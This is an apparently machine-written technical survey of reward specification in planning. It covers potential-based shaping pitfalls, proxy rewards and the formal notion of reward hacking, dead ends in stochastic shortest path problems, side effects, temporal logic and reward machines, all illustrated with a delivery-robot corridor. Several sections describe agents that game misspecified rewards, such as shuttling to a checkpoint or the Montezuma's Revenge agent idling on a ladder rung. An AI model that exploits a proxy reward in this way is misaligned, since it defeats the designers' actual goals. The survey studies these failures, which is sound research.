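The proof requires the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) to be the same for every policy. In tasks that end, this depends on the potentials of the terminal states. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the first exit is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the exit with no reward becomes optimal for any γ above about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no bonus on the final step, but then the potentials of the states just before the exits cause the same problem. Setting the potential to 0 at every terminal state reliably fixes it. In an undiscounted problem where every run reaches a terminal state, any value shared by all terminal states also works.

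"Every terminal state" includes the failures. Suppose the designer of the corridor uses 20 minus the number of steps to the door as the potential, and remembers to set the door's own potential to 0 but forgets the stairwell. The stairwell is three steps from the door, so it keeps a potential of 17. From the start, whose potential is 18, the returns are

door = 9 − 18 = −9

stairwell = −5 + 0.9 × 17 − 18 = −7.7

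The robot chooses to fall down the stairs, even though delivery was optimal by a wide margin without the bonus. If the stairwell's potential were 0, falling in would give a return of −23.

A time limit creates the same leftover potential at whatever state the robot occupies when time runs out. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that learning algorithms always cut runs off, and that the resulting bias depends on the policy. Suppose the corridor has no discounting, a limit of 99 steps and a potential of 15 at the checkpoint. Delivery returns 10, but shuttling returns 15 because the robot is on the checkpoint at step 99 and the run stops before it has to give the potential back. Grześ's remedy is to count the potential as 0 in any state where time runs out, even if the same state keeps its usual potential earlier in the run.

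Setting the leftover term to 0 is right when the limit is part of the task, but not when a planner stops looking ahead only to save computing time. In the second case, the term acts as an estimate of the reward still to come, which Knox recommends adding at the cut-off. Setting it to 0 would remove this estimate from the comparison between plans. Grześ notes that planning with a limited lookahead therefore needs a non-zero potential at the cut-off, and that optimal policies are then guaranteed to stay unchanged only in the limit as the lookahead grows.

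The γ in the bonus must also match the γ in the return. A designer might write Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is correct without discounting, and then plan with γ = 0.9. In the corridor, each trip to the checkpoint and back then gains a tenth of the checkpoint's potential, because the robot loses the potential one step after gaining it and the loss is discounted. Delivery is still optimal for small potentials, but if the potential is above about 21, the robot shuttles forever. With the correct formula, no potential at the checkpoint causes a loop, however large it is.

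### Rewarding the means as well as the end

A potential rewards the robot for moving to a better state and penalizes it for moving to a worse one. Many reward functions instead give the robot a reward for each step it spends in a promising state. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies how much damage this does when the promising state is only a means to something else.

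They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an endless run. The true reward r describes what the person wants for its own sake. The value V\* of a state measures how much reward above the long-run average an optimal policy can expect from there, so a state can have a high value and no reward at all. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* the two if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

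for some β between 0 and 1, where β = 0, the undistorted case, does not count. The larger β is, the more the proxy pays for prospects.

The example has three states. The ordinary state has a reward of 0, and an attempt to leave it succeeds with only a small probability ε. If it succeeds, the agent reaches a stepping stone with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, which has a large reward M and sends it straight back to the ordinary state. The best policy always moves, and the worst stays on the stepping stone, for an average reward of −1.

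With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. If the proxy's reward on the stepping stone is 5 instead of −1, staying there earns 5 per step, while a round trip earns 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The optimal policy for the proxy is therefore the worst policy for the person. Any reward above 0.99 on the stepping stone has this effect, even though the reward at the goal is 100. A β of about 0.02 in the definition is enough.

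Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum degree of conflation β above 0, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has a true average reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε small enough.

V\* works very well as a shaping potential, even though adding as little as 2% of V\* itself to each reward can reverse the plan. Shaping adds V\*(s′) − V\*(s) to each reward, which changes the total over n steps by V\*(sₙ) − V\*(s₀). This change stays bounded, so its effect on the average reward disappears as the run gets longer.

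The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in other environments where high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state with good prospects but poor reward is easy to occupy. They also think their definition of conflation is too strict to hold exactly in practice, so it remains unclear how often real reward functions meet the conditions.

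Marklund and colleagues take their main practical case from a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge had to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level. Its reward function, learned from human feedback, gave high reward for moving up the ladder. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely, because it could reach the goal only once but could be on the top rung at every step. Marklund and colleagues also show how human feedback can produce such a reward. If people choose between steps partly by where those steps lead, but the learning method assumes that they judge only the immediate reward, then with enough data the learned reward is V\* plus a constant.

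### When a proxy can never mislead

A designer may also simplify the true reward by leaving out details that seem minor. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) define a strict sense in which this is safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some policy has a higher proxy return than another but a lower true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

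One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because the omitted room is never worth more than a room the proxy rewards. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy return than cleaning the other two rooms, even though cleaning those two is worth more to the owner. A proxy that ignores differences in the rooms' values can also be hackable. Giving 1 for every room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, but the owner prefers the kitchen.

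These examples assume that the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can choose at random, the proxy that leaves out the kitchen is no longer safe. Cleaning only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. Cleaning only the attic, and only if a coin lands heads, has an expected return of 0.5 under both rewards. The proxy therefore ranks the coin toss higher, even though the owner would prefer the clean kitchen.

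Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies in any finite MDP, a proxy and a true reward are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A true reward plus a correctly written potential-based bonus satisfies this requirement because the bonus leaves the ranking unchanged, but a reward that merely simplifies the task does not.

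The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of *visit counts*, the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. Each policy is therefore a point in a space of visit counts, and the return under each reward function increases fastest in one fixed direction across that space. If two reward functions have different directions, some move increases one return and decreases the other. Stochastic policies fill a solid region, so a small move of this kind from a point inside it reaches another policy, and the two policies form a hackable pair. Considering only policies within some margin of the best proxy return doesn't prevent this, because those policies also fill a solid region, as do policies that are almost deterministic.

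Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies containing at least two with different visit counts, every reward function has an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to it nor constant. Because there are gaps between the policies in a finite set, they can gradually change the true reward until two policies that had different returns first have the same return. At that point the ranking has changed, but no pair of policies has reversed order. The result applies to the deterministic policies of a finite MDP. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves unhackability for only two policies, the optimal policy for its current proxy and a reference policy.

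### What this means for a planner

Skalse and colleagues had in mind learners that pass through many policies on the way to a good one and might stop at any of them. An exact planner returns an optimal policy, so it matters little how the proxy ranks the bad ones. In the four-place corridor with a bonus of 2 per arrival, the proxy is hackable because it ranks shuttling for ever, with a proxy return of 10.5 and a true return of 0, above a policy that falls down the stairwell one time in ten and otherwise delivers, with a proxy return of 9.4 and a true return of 7.6. An exact planner still delivers at once, because that has the highest proxy return, 11, and the highest true return, 9.

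The theorem therefore does not show that a planner with a simplified reward will misbehave. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) rejects the definition as clearly too restrictive, because almost no proxy satisfies it.

The result matters more for approximate planners. In the same corridor, delivery beats endless shuttling by only 0.47 on the proxy, which is less than 5% of the optimal proxy return. A planner that accepts any policy within 0.5 of the optimum may therefore return the one that never delivers. The theorem guarantees that some misranked pair exists within any such margin, but not that the two policies differ much in true return. To find out how much they differ, a designer has to compare the true returns of policies that are close to optimal on the proxy.

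An unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee a good plan either. A constant reward is unhackable relative to every reward function, but it makes every policy optimal. The cleaning proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't randomise, but it gives the same return for cleaning the other two rooms as for cleaning all three, so a planner can choose either plan.

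## Proofs and benchmark runs for planners given a goal

Most of the failures described so far came from numbers that a designer assigned to steps or places along the way. When the designer declares a goal instead, the only such number is a positive cost for each step until the robot reaches the goal.

In the four-place corridor, the goal is the door and each move costs 1. The robot has no checkpoint bonus to collect twice, and falling down the stairwell does not count as finishing. The corridor does not meet the SSP conditions because the robot cannot climb out of the stairwell to reach the door. If the robot could reach the door from every state, these costs would satisfy the conditions, and the optimal policy would reach the door with probability 1, even if the designer lengthened the corridor or raised the cost per move to 5.

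### Why dead ends break the guarantee

The stairwell is now a dead end where the robot incurs a cost of 1 per step forever. If every move succeeds, the planner still chooses delivery, because delivery from the start costs 2 and any policy that enters the stairwell has infinite cost. Value iteration fails to converge, but Kolobov and colleagues show that heuristic search from a known initial state can avoid this problem. It updates only the states that its current best plan can reach, so a dead end's estimated cost rises until the plan no longer goes there.

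Suppose that every move near the stairwell has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending the robot down it. A thousandth of an infinite cost is still infinite, so a careful policy that fails once in a thousand runs has the same expected cost as one that fails half the time or one that steers straight into the stairwell. A planner that minimizes expected cost therefore cannot rank the three.

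Kolobov and colleagues describe two ways to restore a ranking, each suited to a different kind of failure. Someone who may miss a concert because of a flight connection can set the penalty for failure at the price of the ticket. Climbers on Everest may regard death as infinitely bad, and would first want the plan with the best chance of success. The second approach builds on an earlier one that ignores cost.

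### Maximising the chance of success

*Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2020; first presented in 2011) uses the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. Assigning a cost to inserting a control rod is hard, and assigning one to a failed shutdown is harder. A planner that maximises the probability of success needs neither number. It uses a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, with no discounting, so the expected return equals the probability of success.

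This objective doesn't depend on how long a plan takes. In the reliable corridor, a plan that delivers at once succeeds with probability 1, and so does one that first goes back and forth a thousand times. Going back and forth forever succeeds with probability 0, but a planner can still end up with that policy. The start and the checkpoint both have a value of 1 because the robot can still deliver from either, so stepping back from the checkpoint has the same value as stepping through the door. A planner that accepts any action with the highest value may therefore step back every time. In the reactor, the equivalent loop is inserting the control rods and raising them again.

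Loops that carry no penalty can also give the planner the wrong values. Suppose a passage joins two halls, A and B, and a staircase leads from B to the door. The robot gets down the stairs safely nine times in ten, so both halls have a true value of 0.9. Heuristic search starts from optimistic estimates, here 1 for each hall. From A, the best move is to B, which has an estimate of 1. From B, taking the stairs is worth 0.9, but going back to A appears to be worth 1. Neither estimate ever falls, so under the policy that looks best, the robot walks between the halls forever.

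The reactor paper's remedy is *trap elimination*, which works as follows:

1. Update the estimates in the usual way until they stop changing.
2. Draw a graph of all the moves that look best under those estimates. Look for a trap, which is a group of states that can all reach one another, contains no goal and has no best-looking move leading out.
3. If no action of any kind leads out of the trap, its states are dead ends and their value becomes 0. If some action does lead out, the robot can walk to that exit for free from anywhere in the group, so every state in it gets the value of the best exit. Here both halls drop to 0.9.
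4. Repeat until no traps remain.

The planner then chooses actions by working backwards from the goal. It gives a state an action only if that action has some chance of leading to the goal or to a state that already has an action. In hall B it chooses the stairs, because they lead to the door, and in hall A it chooses the passage to B. This rules out endless walking between the halls, but the route may be longer than necessary.

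The same paper extends the method to problems with other rewards, provided that no policy can collect an unlimited total of positive rewards. This excludes problems where the robot can collect a checkpoint bonus again and again. The planner considers only policies that are certain to reach the goal from the start state, even if another policy has a higher return. The paper acknowledges that this restriction may seem unnatural in decision theory, but argues that a large enough reward at the goal would lead to the same choice, and that restricting the search spares the designer from working out how large that reward must be.

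Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016), in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning*, tested many planners of this kind on 1,089 problems. Their improved form of trap elimination raised the share of problems solved by 32% on the benchmarks with cycles. They also studied tasks with a fixed budget, where every action uses some of it and the state records how much is left. The robot can then never return to the same state, so endless loops are impossible and the planner needs no trap elimination. But the robot may still waste steps. If the door is ten steps away and the budget is 30 steps, a plan that wastes 20 has the same chance of success as one that goes straight there.

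### A price for giving up

A finite penalty D for failure brings cost back into the comparison. The obvious way to do this is to charge D whenever the robot enters a dead end, but the planner does not know in advance which states are dead ends. The charge also has an odd effect. Suppose the only action in some state costs ε(D + 1), reaches the goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leads to a dead end. Its expected cost is

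ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε

A state with some chance of success therefore costs more than a dead end, however large D is.

Kolobov and colleagues avoid this by letting the robot give up in any state and pay D:

J(s) = min{ D, min over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′)] }

Here J is the expected cost from a state and C is the cost of an action. The formula is equivalent to adding an action that costs D and moves straight to the goal. The planner can then reach the goal with certainty from every state, so the task is an ordinary SSP that standard planners can solve.

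In one example, a robot at the start can take a sure route to the goal that costs 3, or a gamble that costs 1 and is equally likely to reach the goal or a dead end. If the dead end carries a penalty of D, the gamble has an expected cost of 1 + 0.5D.

| Penalty D | Give up at once | Gamble | Sure route | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | give up |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | gamble |
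| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | gamble or sure route |
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 3 | sure route |

The planner gives up if D is below 2, takes the risky route if D is between 2 and 4, and takes the sure route if D is above 4. At exactly 4, the risky and sure routes are both optimal, even though the risky one succeeds half as often.

D is really a reward for reaching the goal. If a policy succeeds with probability P, its expected cost, including the penalty, is

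expected action cost + D(1 − P) = D − (D × P − expected action cost)

Minimising this is the same as maximising D × P minus the action cost, so the planner behaves as if reaching the goal gave a reward of D and stopping early gave none. The designer therefore still has to choose a reward, despite wanting only to state a goal.

The right value of D also depends on the building, as the pit penalty did. With a cost of 1 per step, the robot gives up at once whenever the door is more than D steps away. Freire and Delgado (2017) prove in *GUBS* that for any fixed D, there is a task where the planner prefers the less reliable of two policies. In their construction, the sure route costs more than D.

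Giving up is a milder failure than jumping into a pit, and it also has a lower total cost. A robot can always stop where it is and incur only the penalty D, while jumping adds the cost of a step. But D is the same for every failure, so a robot smashed at the bottom of the stairs incurs the same penalty as one that has stopped safely in the corridor. A designer who cares about the difference has to add a cost for damage.

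### Success first, cost second

For failures that no reduction in cost can justify, Kolobov and colleagues rank policies by probability of success and use cost only to break ties. This criterion is called *lexicographic* because dictionaries order words in the same way, by the first letter and then by the second.

The planner first computes the highest possible probability of success, P\*(s), from each state. It then discards the dead ends and every action that would lower this probability. Among the remaining actions, it minimises the expected cost of the runs that succeed. To do that, it replaces each transition probability with the probability of that transition given eventual success:

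P(s′ | s, a) × P\*(s′) / P\*(s)

Suppose an action leads to a safe corridor with probability 0.6, a risky one with probability 0.3 and a dead end with probability 0.1. If the safe corridor always leads to the goal and the risky one does so half the time, P\*(s) is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. Among successful runs, 0.6/0.75 = 80% pass through the safe corridor and 20% through the risky one. Considering only successful runs removes the dead ends and leaves an ordinary SSP, whose positive step costs rule out the needless delay that maximizing goal probability alone allows.

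In the three-state example, this criterion always selects the sure route, even if the route costs a million instead of 3. Freire and Delgado prove that it can accept an arbitrarily large increase in cost for an arbitrarily small gain in probability. In their example, a person wants to cross a river that has a waterfall downstream. Walking further upstream before swimming makes the crossing safer, and after 10,000 metres there is a bridge. Under the lexicographic criterion, the person always walks to the bridge, even if swimming from just short of it is almost as safe.

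Under this criterion, the planner also never chooses to stop while any chance of success remains. If the only way to the door is a leap across the stairwell that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the planner makes the robot leap, because stopping safely has a success probability of 0 and the criterion does not account for damage to the robot.

Kolobov and colleagues state that, once D is above some threshold, the finite penalty gives exactly the same optimal policies as the lexicographic criterion. A large enough D does rule out every policy with a lower probability of success, but the two criteria can rank equally reliable policies differently. Suppose two routes each succeed nine times in ten. The first costs 10 when it succeeds and 500 when it fails, all incurred before success becomes impossible. The second costs 12 either way. The first route is optimal under the lexicographic criterion,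 which counts only the costs of successful runs. The second is optimal under a very large D, because the expected penalties are equal and the average costs over all runs are 59 and 12. Freire and Delgado prove that the two criteria break ties the same way when both policies are certain to succeed and D is large enough.

Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, also put success first, but they count the cost of failed runs, so their criterion would choose the second route. They report planning up to ten times faster than the previous state of the art.

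### Runs on two benchmark domains

Kolobov and colleagues compared the finite penalty with the lexicographic criterion on 21 problems from planning competitions. Six came from Exploding Blocks World, where a block may explode and destroy what is underneath when the robot puts it down. The other 15 came from a driving domain called Drive. Most of the problems had dead ends that no policy could avoid with certainty.

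For each problem, the researchers tried to pick a penalty they could easily justify. With D = 500, the resulting policy was optimal under both criteria on all 21 problems. The finite-penalty planner was at least ten times faster, and its advantage was greatest on problems where the robot could avoid every dead end. On those problems, the optimistic estimate of 1 for every state's success probability is already correct, but trap elimination has to build a graph of every reachable state and every action to confirm it.

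A large penalty D could slow the planner down. If a dead end starts with an estimated cost of 0 and each update adds 1, the planner needs D updates to reach the correct cost of D. Repeating the runs with D = 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5. The planner used methods that recognise most dead ends immediately and set their cost to D. With those methods switched off, the running time rose by orders of magnitude.

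On these problems, then, a designer could have set D far too high with almost no increase in computing time. But a very high D also brings back the extreme caution of the lexicographic criterion. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to choose D, although they say it is usually easy to guess from looking at the problem. Those guesses came from planning researchers, and the later experiments test whether other people state goals correctly.

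### Trading reliability against cost

Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion that would accept a slightly higher risk for a large saving, with parameters that a designer could set before seeing the task. They score each run by

U = u(C) + K if the run reaches the goal, and U = u(C) if it does not

where C is the total cost of the run, u is a bounded function that falls as the cost rises, and K is a constant bonus for success. The planner maximises the expected score. If K is larger than the whole range of u, every successful run scores higher than every failed run, whatever the two cost. They call the criterion GUBS, for "goals with utility-based semantics".

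They also prove a limit on how much reliability the planner can give up. A policy with success probability P′ can beat a more reliable one with probability P only if

P′/P > K/(K + range of u)

If u ranges from 0 to 1 and K is 1, the right-hand side is one half, so the 50% gamble in the three-state example can never beat the sure route, whatever the sure route costs. If K is above 89, a policy that succeeds 89% of the time can never beat one that succeeds 90% of the time, even if the first costs 1 and the second costs 1,000.

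Within that limit, the outcome depends on the shape of u. Freire and Delgado's experiments use u(C) = e^(−λC) with λ = 0.1. Suppose K is 1 and the gamble still has a cost of 1 but now succeeds nine times in ten. The planner then chooses the sure route only if its cost is below about 3.4. With λ = 0.01, that threshold rises to about 23. The designer now has to set two numbers, K and λ, instead of one, D. K has a clear meaning that does not depend on the building, but λ has to match the scale of the costs.

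This u also acts like a discount factor, since each unit of cost multiplies it by about 0.905. Using it therefore reintroduces some of the risk-seeking behavior that Koenig and Liu found with discounting.

Freire and Delgado compared GUBS with the finite penalty and with discounting on a simulated river five squares wide and 100 long. Crossing by the bridge always succeeded but cost 201. With K = 1, GUBS reached the other side more than 96% of the time at all three strengths of current. At the two weaker strengths, the three methods offered similar trade-offs between cost and success. In the strongest current, GUBS had a lower chance of success than the other two for the same expected cost, though a smaller λ narrowed the gap. GUBS did not find better policies in these runs, so the reason to prefer it is its guarantees.

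An optimal GUBS policy also has to depend on the cost the robot has already accumulated. With λ = 0.1 and K = 1, suppose the robot can choose between the gamble that succeeds nine times in ten and a sure route that costs 4. At the start of a run, the gamble scores 1.71 and the sure route 1.67. Once the robot has accumulated a cost of 10, the sure route scores higher, 1.25 to 1.20, because u has flattened out and further costs matter less. In *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019) prove that, with this exponential u, there is a level of accumulated cost beyond which the planner can put success first. The policy therefore has a finite description, which allowed them to write the first exact algorithm, although storing the policy can still take a lot of memory.

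In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion* (2024), Crispino, Freire and Delgado compare criteria by how much reliability they guarantee. A criterion has strength α if the policy it prefers always has at least α times the success probability of any alternative. The lexicographic criterion has strength 1. The finite penalty guarantees only strength 0, which is no guarantee. GUBS can have any strength between 0 and 1, depending on K.

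In one example, a traveller at home at 11 a.m. has to be at the airport by 11 p.m. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999, and leaving in two hours with probability 0.998. The lexicographic criterion makes the traveller leave now. With a finite penalty, the traveller may leave now, leave later or not go at all. Under GUBS at strength 0.998, the traveller may leave at either time but never stays at home.

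A designer can also limit the probability of failure directly. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) minimises cost among policies that fail with probability at most ε. The designer then doesn't have to choose D, whose effect on the failure rate is unclear. But the planner will use the full allowance whenever that lowers the cost. With a limit of 25% in the three-state example, the best policy chooses the gamble or the sure route with equal probability. Its average cost is 2, and it fails 25% of the time, even if the designer meant 25% as the worst tolerable rate.

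Minimum success rates have a similar weakness. Steinmetz and colleagues study planners that only have to reach the goal with at least a given probability. Once a policy meets the threshold, it can mark the remaining states "don't care", meaning any action is acceptable there. If the required rate is 90% and the main route already achieves it, the specification allows a robot to do anything, including drive down the stairs, in the other 10% of runs.

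Treszkai and Belle (2019), in *A Correctness Result for Synthesizing Plans With Loops in Stochastic Domains*, let the designer set separate thresholds for finishing and succeeding, for example that more than 80% of runs must end and more than 60% must reach the goal. Their planner keeps useful loops, such as retrying a failed grip on an object, and distinguishes them from loops that never end. If each attempt to grip works half the time, the chance that the first ten all fail is below one in a thousand. The planner also detects groups of loops that each seem to have an exit but only lead into one another. The example thresholds would still allow a plan to loop forever in 15% of runs.

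In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) rank ways of writing goals by what they can express. They put planning goals written as logical conditions level with ordinary per-step rewards, and lexicographic and constrained objectives above both. On that view, a reward function can describe any behaviour that a plain goal can. The advantage of a plain goal is that the designer has fewer numbers to get wrong.

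### Side effects

All of these criteria assume that the goal describes everything the designer wants. In the parcel example, the designer could set the goal as "the robot is at the door" and penalize moving with the parcel more than moving without it. The optimal plan would still leave the parcel behind. It reaches the goal with certainty, so no rule about dead ends or success probabilities would reject it.

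In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise define a side effect as any change a plan causes in the real world that the goal did not explicitly call for. In one of their examples, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory. The most direct route satisfies the goal, but the oil trail blocks the way for a beaver and a raccoon. The truck could avoid most of the harm by cleaning a few squares.

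In the past, they argue, the same people usually wrote the model and the goal together, so the model contained little that the goal did not cover. That may change as planners begin to use models learned from data. They list six ways in which someone might then leave something out of a goal:

- The person does not think of the side effect, such as a vase in the robot's path.
- The person misunderstands a term in the model, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
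- The model has a term for the side effect, but the person does not know about it.
- The model has no term for the side effect.
- The model wrongly treats the side effect as impossible.
- The person expects the planner to use common sense, as a human assistant would.

This position paper does not measure how often any of these happens, but the list shows where better planning could help. Even though the goal never mentions the vase, a planner can take the damage into account, but only if its model includes the vase and predicts that it will break.

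The simplest remedy is to choose the plan that changes the fewest facts. This requires no information about what people value, but it counts harmful and harmless changes equally. For example, if going around a vase meant opening two doors, the planner would break the vase, because that changes one fact instead of two.

Klassen and colleagues' other methods are based on a plan's effects on other agents. Given a list of goals that other agents might have, the planner can minimise the number that its plan puts out of reach. It can also check whether agents that follow particular policies will still reach their goals. In the oil example, both methods would favour cleaning up, because the animals could then get through. However, someone has to supply the list, and in these experiments the researchers wrote it by hand, along with models that already included the oil. They also say that the methods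 still need to handle action costs. Once the methods do, a designer will again have to choose numbers, this time to set how much extra driving is worth one unblocked path.

Other researchers have proposed involving the user. Zhang, Durfee and Singh's planner queries the user about which features of the environment it may change, but this works only if the model includes the relevant features. Nguyen and colleagues' planner offers several different plans and lets the user choose. A user who knows about the vase can then reject the plan that would break it, even if the model has no vase. Klassen and colleagues point out, though, that choosing between plans may take more effort than people can always spare.

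## Proofs about temporal logic and reward machines

A declared goal covers only the end of a run, but a designer may also care about what happens on the way, such as the order of two errands or whether the robot ever drives through a spill. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to verify systems, describes whole runs.

### Eventually, always and until

An LTL formula is built from propositions, which are statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot is at the door". It uses the logical operators *not* (¬), *and* (∧), *or* (∨) and *if … then* (→), and the time operators F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until").

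| Requirement for the delivery robot | Formula |
|---|---|
| reach the door at some point | F door |
| never fall down the stairwell | G ¬stairwell |
| stay out of the stairwell until reaching the door | ¬stairwell U door |
| visit the post room, then the door | F (post room ∧ F door) |
| return to the charger again and again | G F charger |

A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, and the planner looks for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying it. For "F door", this is the same as maximising the probability of reaching a goal.

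"Until" has a strong and a weak version. The strong version, which the table uses, requires the robot to reach the door. *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Kabanza and Slaney, 2002) uses the weak version, which also accepts a run that never reaches the door, as long as the robot stays out of the stairwell. If every route to the door carries some risk of a fall, a planner that uses the weak version for the third formula makes the robot stand still for ever.

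Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, outline the standard way to plan for a formula:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a finite device that reads the propositions at each step and changes its own state accordingly.
2. Build a *product* MDP, in which each state is a pair: the robot's state and the automaton's state.
3. Find the groups of product states in which the robot can stay for ever while satisfying the formula.
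4. Maximise the probability of reaching one of those groups.

The size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, but *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that formulas in practice are often simple enough for existing tools to build the automaton in milliseconds.

The last step has the same problem of endless postponement that trap elimination fixes. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) shows that this problem can occur with only two states. Instead of trap elimination, it proposes looking for a policy that achieves the highest value in the least time.

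### A penalty that works in one building and fails in another

Littman and colleagues use a small example to argue that a formula can express a task that a penalty cannot. A robot must reach a goal without entering a bad state. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state for one step and then to the goal. Action a₂ avoids bad states and reaches the goal in the same number of steps, except that with probability p the robot slips into a bad state it can never leave. The chance of success is 0 for a₁ and 1 − p for a₂, so a₂ is better whenever p is below 1.

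Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching g and −r for every step in a bad state, with γ = 0.8. The returns are

a₁ = −r + γ

a₂ = (1 − p)γ − pr/(1 − γ)

so a₂ is optimal only if

r(1 − p/(1 − γ)) > pγ

At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. At p = 0.3, the left-hand side is −0.5r, so no positive penalty works. A robot that slips incurs the penalty forever, which totals 5r after discounting, so the expected penalty is 1.5r for a₂, compared with r for a₁. Raising r widens the gap. A value of r below −0.48 would satisfy the inequality but would reward the robot for entering bad states.

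The formula ¬b U g makes a₂ optimal at both slip probabilities. The 2017 paper names a₁ here, but its own argument requires a₂. Littman and colleagues explain that the formula adds a memory of whether b has already occurred. The task depends only on whether the robot has ever been in a bad state, while the total from a reward on states depends on how often it is in one.

How the designer uses the memory also matters. The designer could use it to penalize only the first bad state, or to withhold the reward at g once b has occurred.

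| Slip probability p | Penalty for every step in b | Penalty for the first b only | No reward at g after b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | r above 0.16 | r above 0.09 | always works |
| 0.3 | no positive r works | r above 0.34 | always works |
| 0.9 | no positive r works | r above 7.2 | always works |

A one-time penalty can always work, but how large it must be still depends on the building. Withholding the reward removes that dependence, because a₁ then returns 0 and a₂ returns (1 − p)γ.

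Littman and colleagues conclude that no reward function creates the right incentives at p = 0.3, but this is true only if every bad state has the same penalty. A designer who assigns −1 to the bad state on the way to g and 0 to the inescapable one makes a₂ optimal for every p below 1. But the designer has to know which bad state is which, and these rewards may be wrong for another building.

### The same memory as a reward machine

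A *reward machine* stores this memory in a form that a planner can use directly. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a finite set of machine states, a rule for moving between them when certain events occur, and a reward function for each machine state. In the paper's example, a robot should fetch coffee and deliver it to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state u₀ and moves to u₁ when the robot picks up the coffee. Reaching the office while the machine is in u₁ earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward.

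For ¬b U g, the machine needs one working state and two final ones. The machine stops as soon as g or b occurs, giving a reward of 1 if g occurs first and 0 if b does.

With a reward machine, the reward depends on the past only through the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that pairs of robot state and machine state can serve as the states of an ordinary MDP with the same returns, so value iteration works unchanged.

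In the four-place corridor, a reward machine with two working states can give the 3 points for the checkpoint on the first arrival only. With γ = 0.9, delivering at once returns 12 and making one detour first returns 10.3, so the robot delivers. The loop disappears because the robot has no second bonus to collect. But the machine does not prevent early stopping. If the designer also subtracts 20 for every move, delivery returns −26 and the stairwell −25, so the robot still goes down the stairwell.

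A reward machine has finitely many states, so it can count only up to some fixed limit. For instance, it cannot check that a robot has returned exactly as many trolleys as it took out if there is no limit on how many it can take. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) extends reward machines with a language that can express such counting and conditions on earlier observations.

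### Tasks that no memoryless reward can express

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current step. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed with such a reward. Under one of their definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if the acceptable policies are exactly the optimal ones.

In a grid where the state records only the robot's position, the task "always move in the same direction" has four acceptable policies: always north, always east, always south and always west. No Markov reward makes exactly these four optimal.

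A smaller example shows why. A robot moves between two rooms and has two actions, and the designer wants it to use each action in exactly one room. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each room, so using the same action in both rooms is also optimal, which the designer wanted to rule out.

Because a planner returns only one policy, a designer who would be happy with "always north" can avoid this limit by rewarding moves north. The limit matters when the designer wants to leave the choice of direction open, because any reward that makes all four policies optimal also makes others optimal, and the planner may return one of those.

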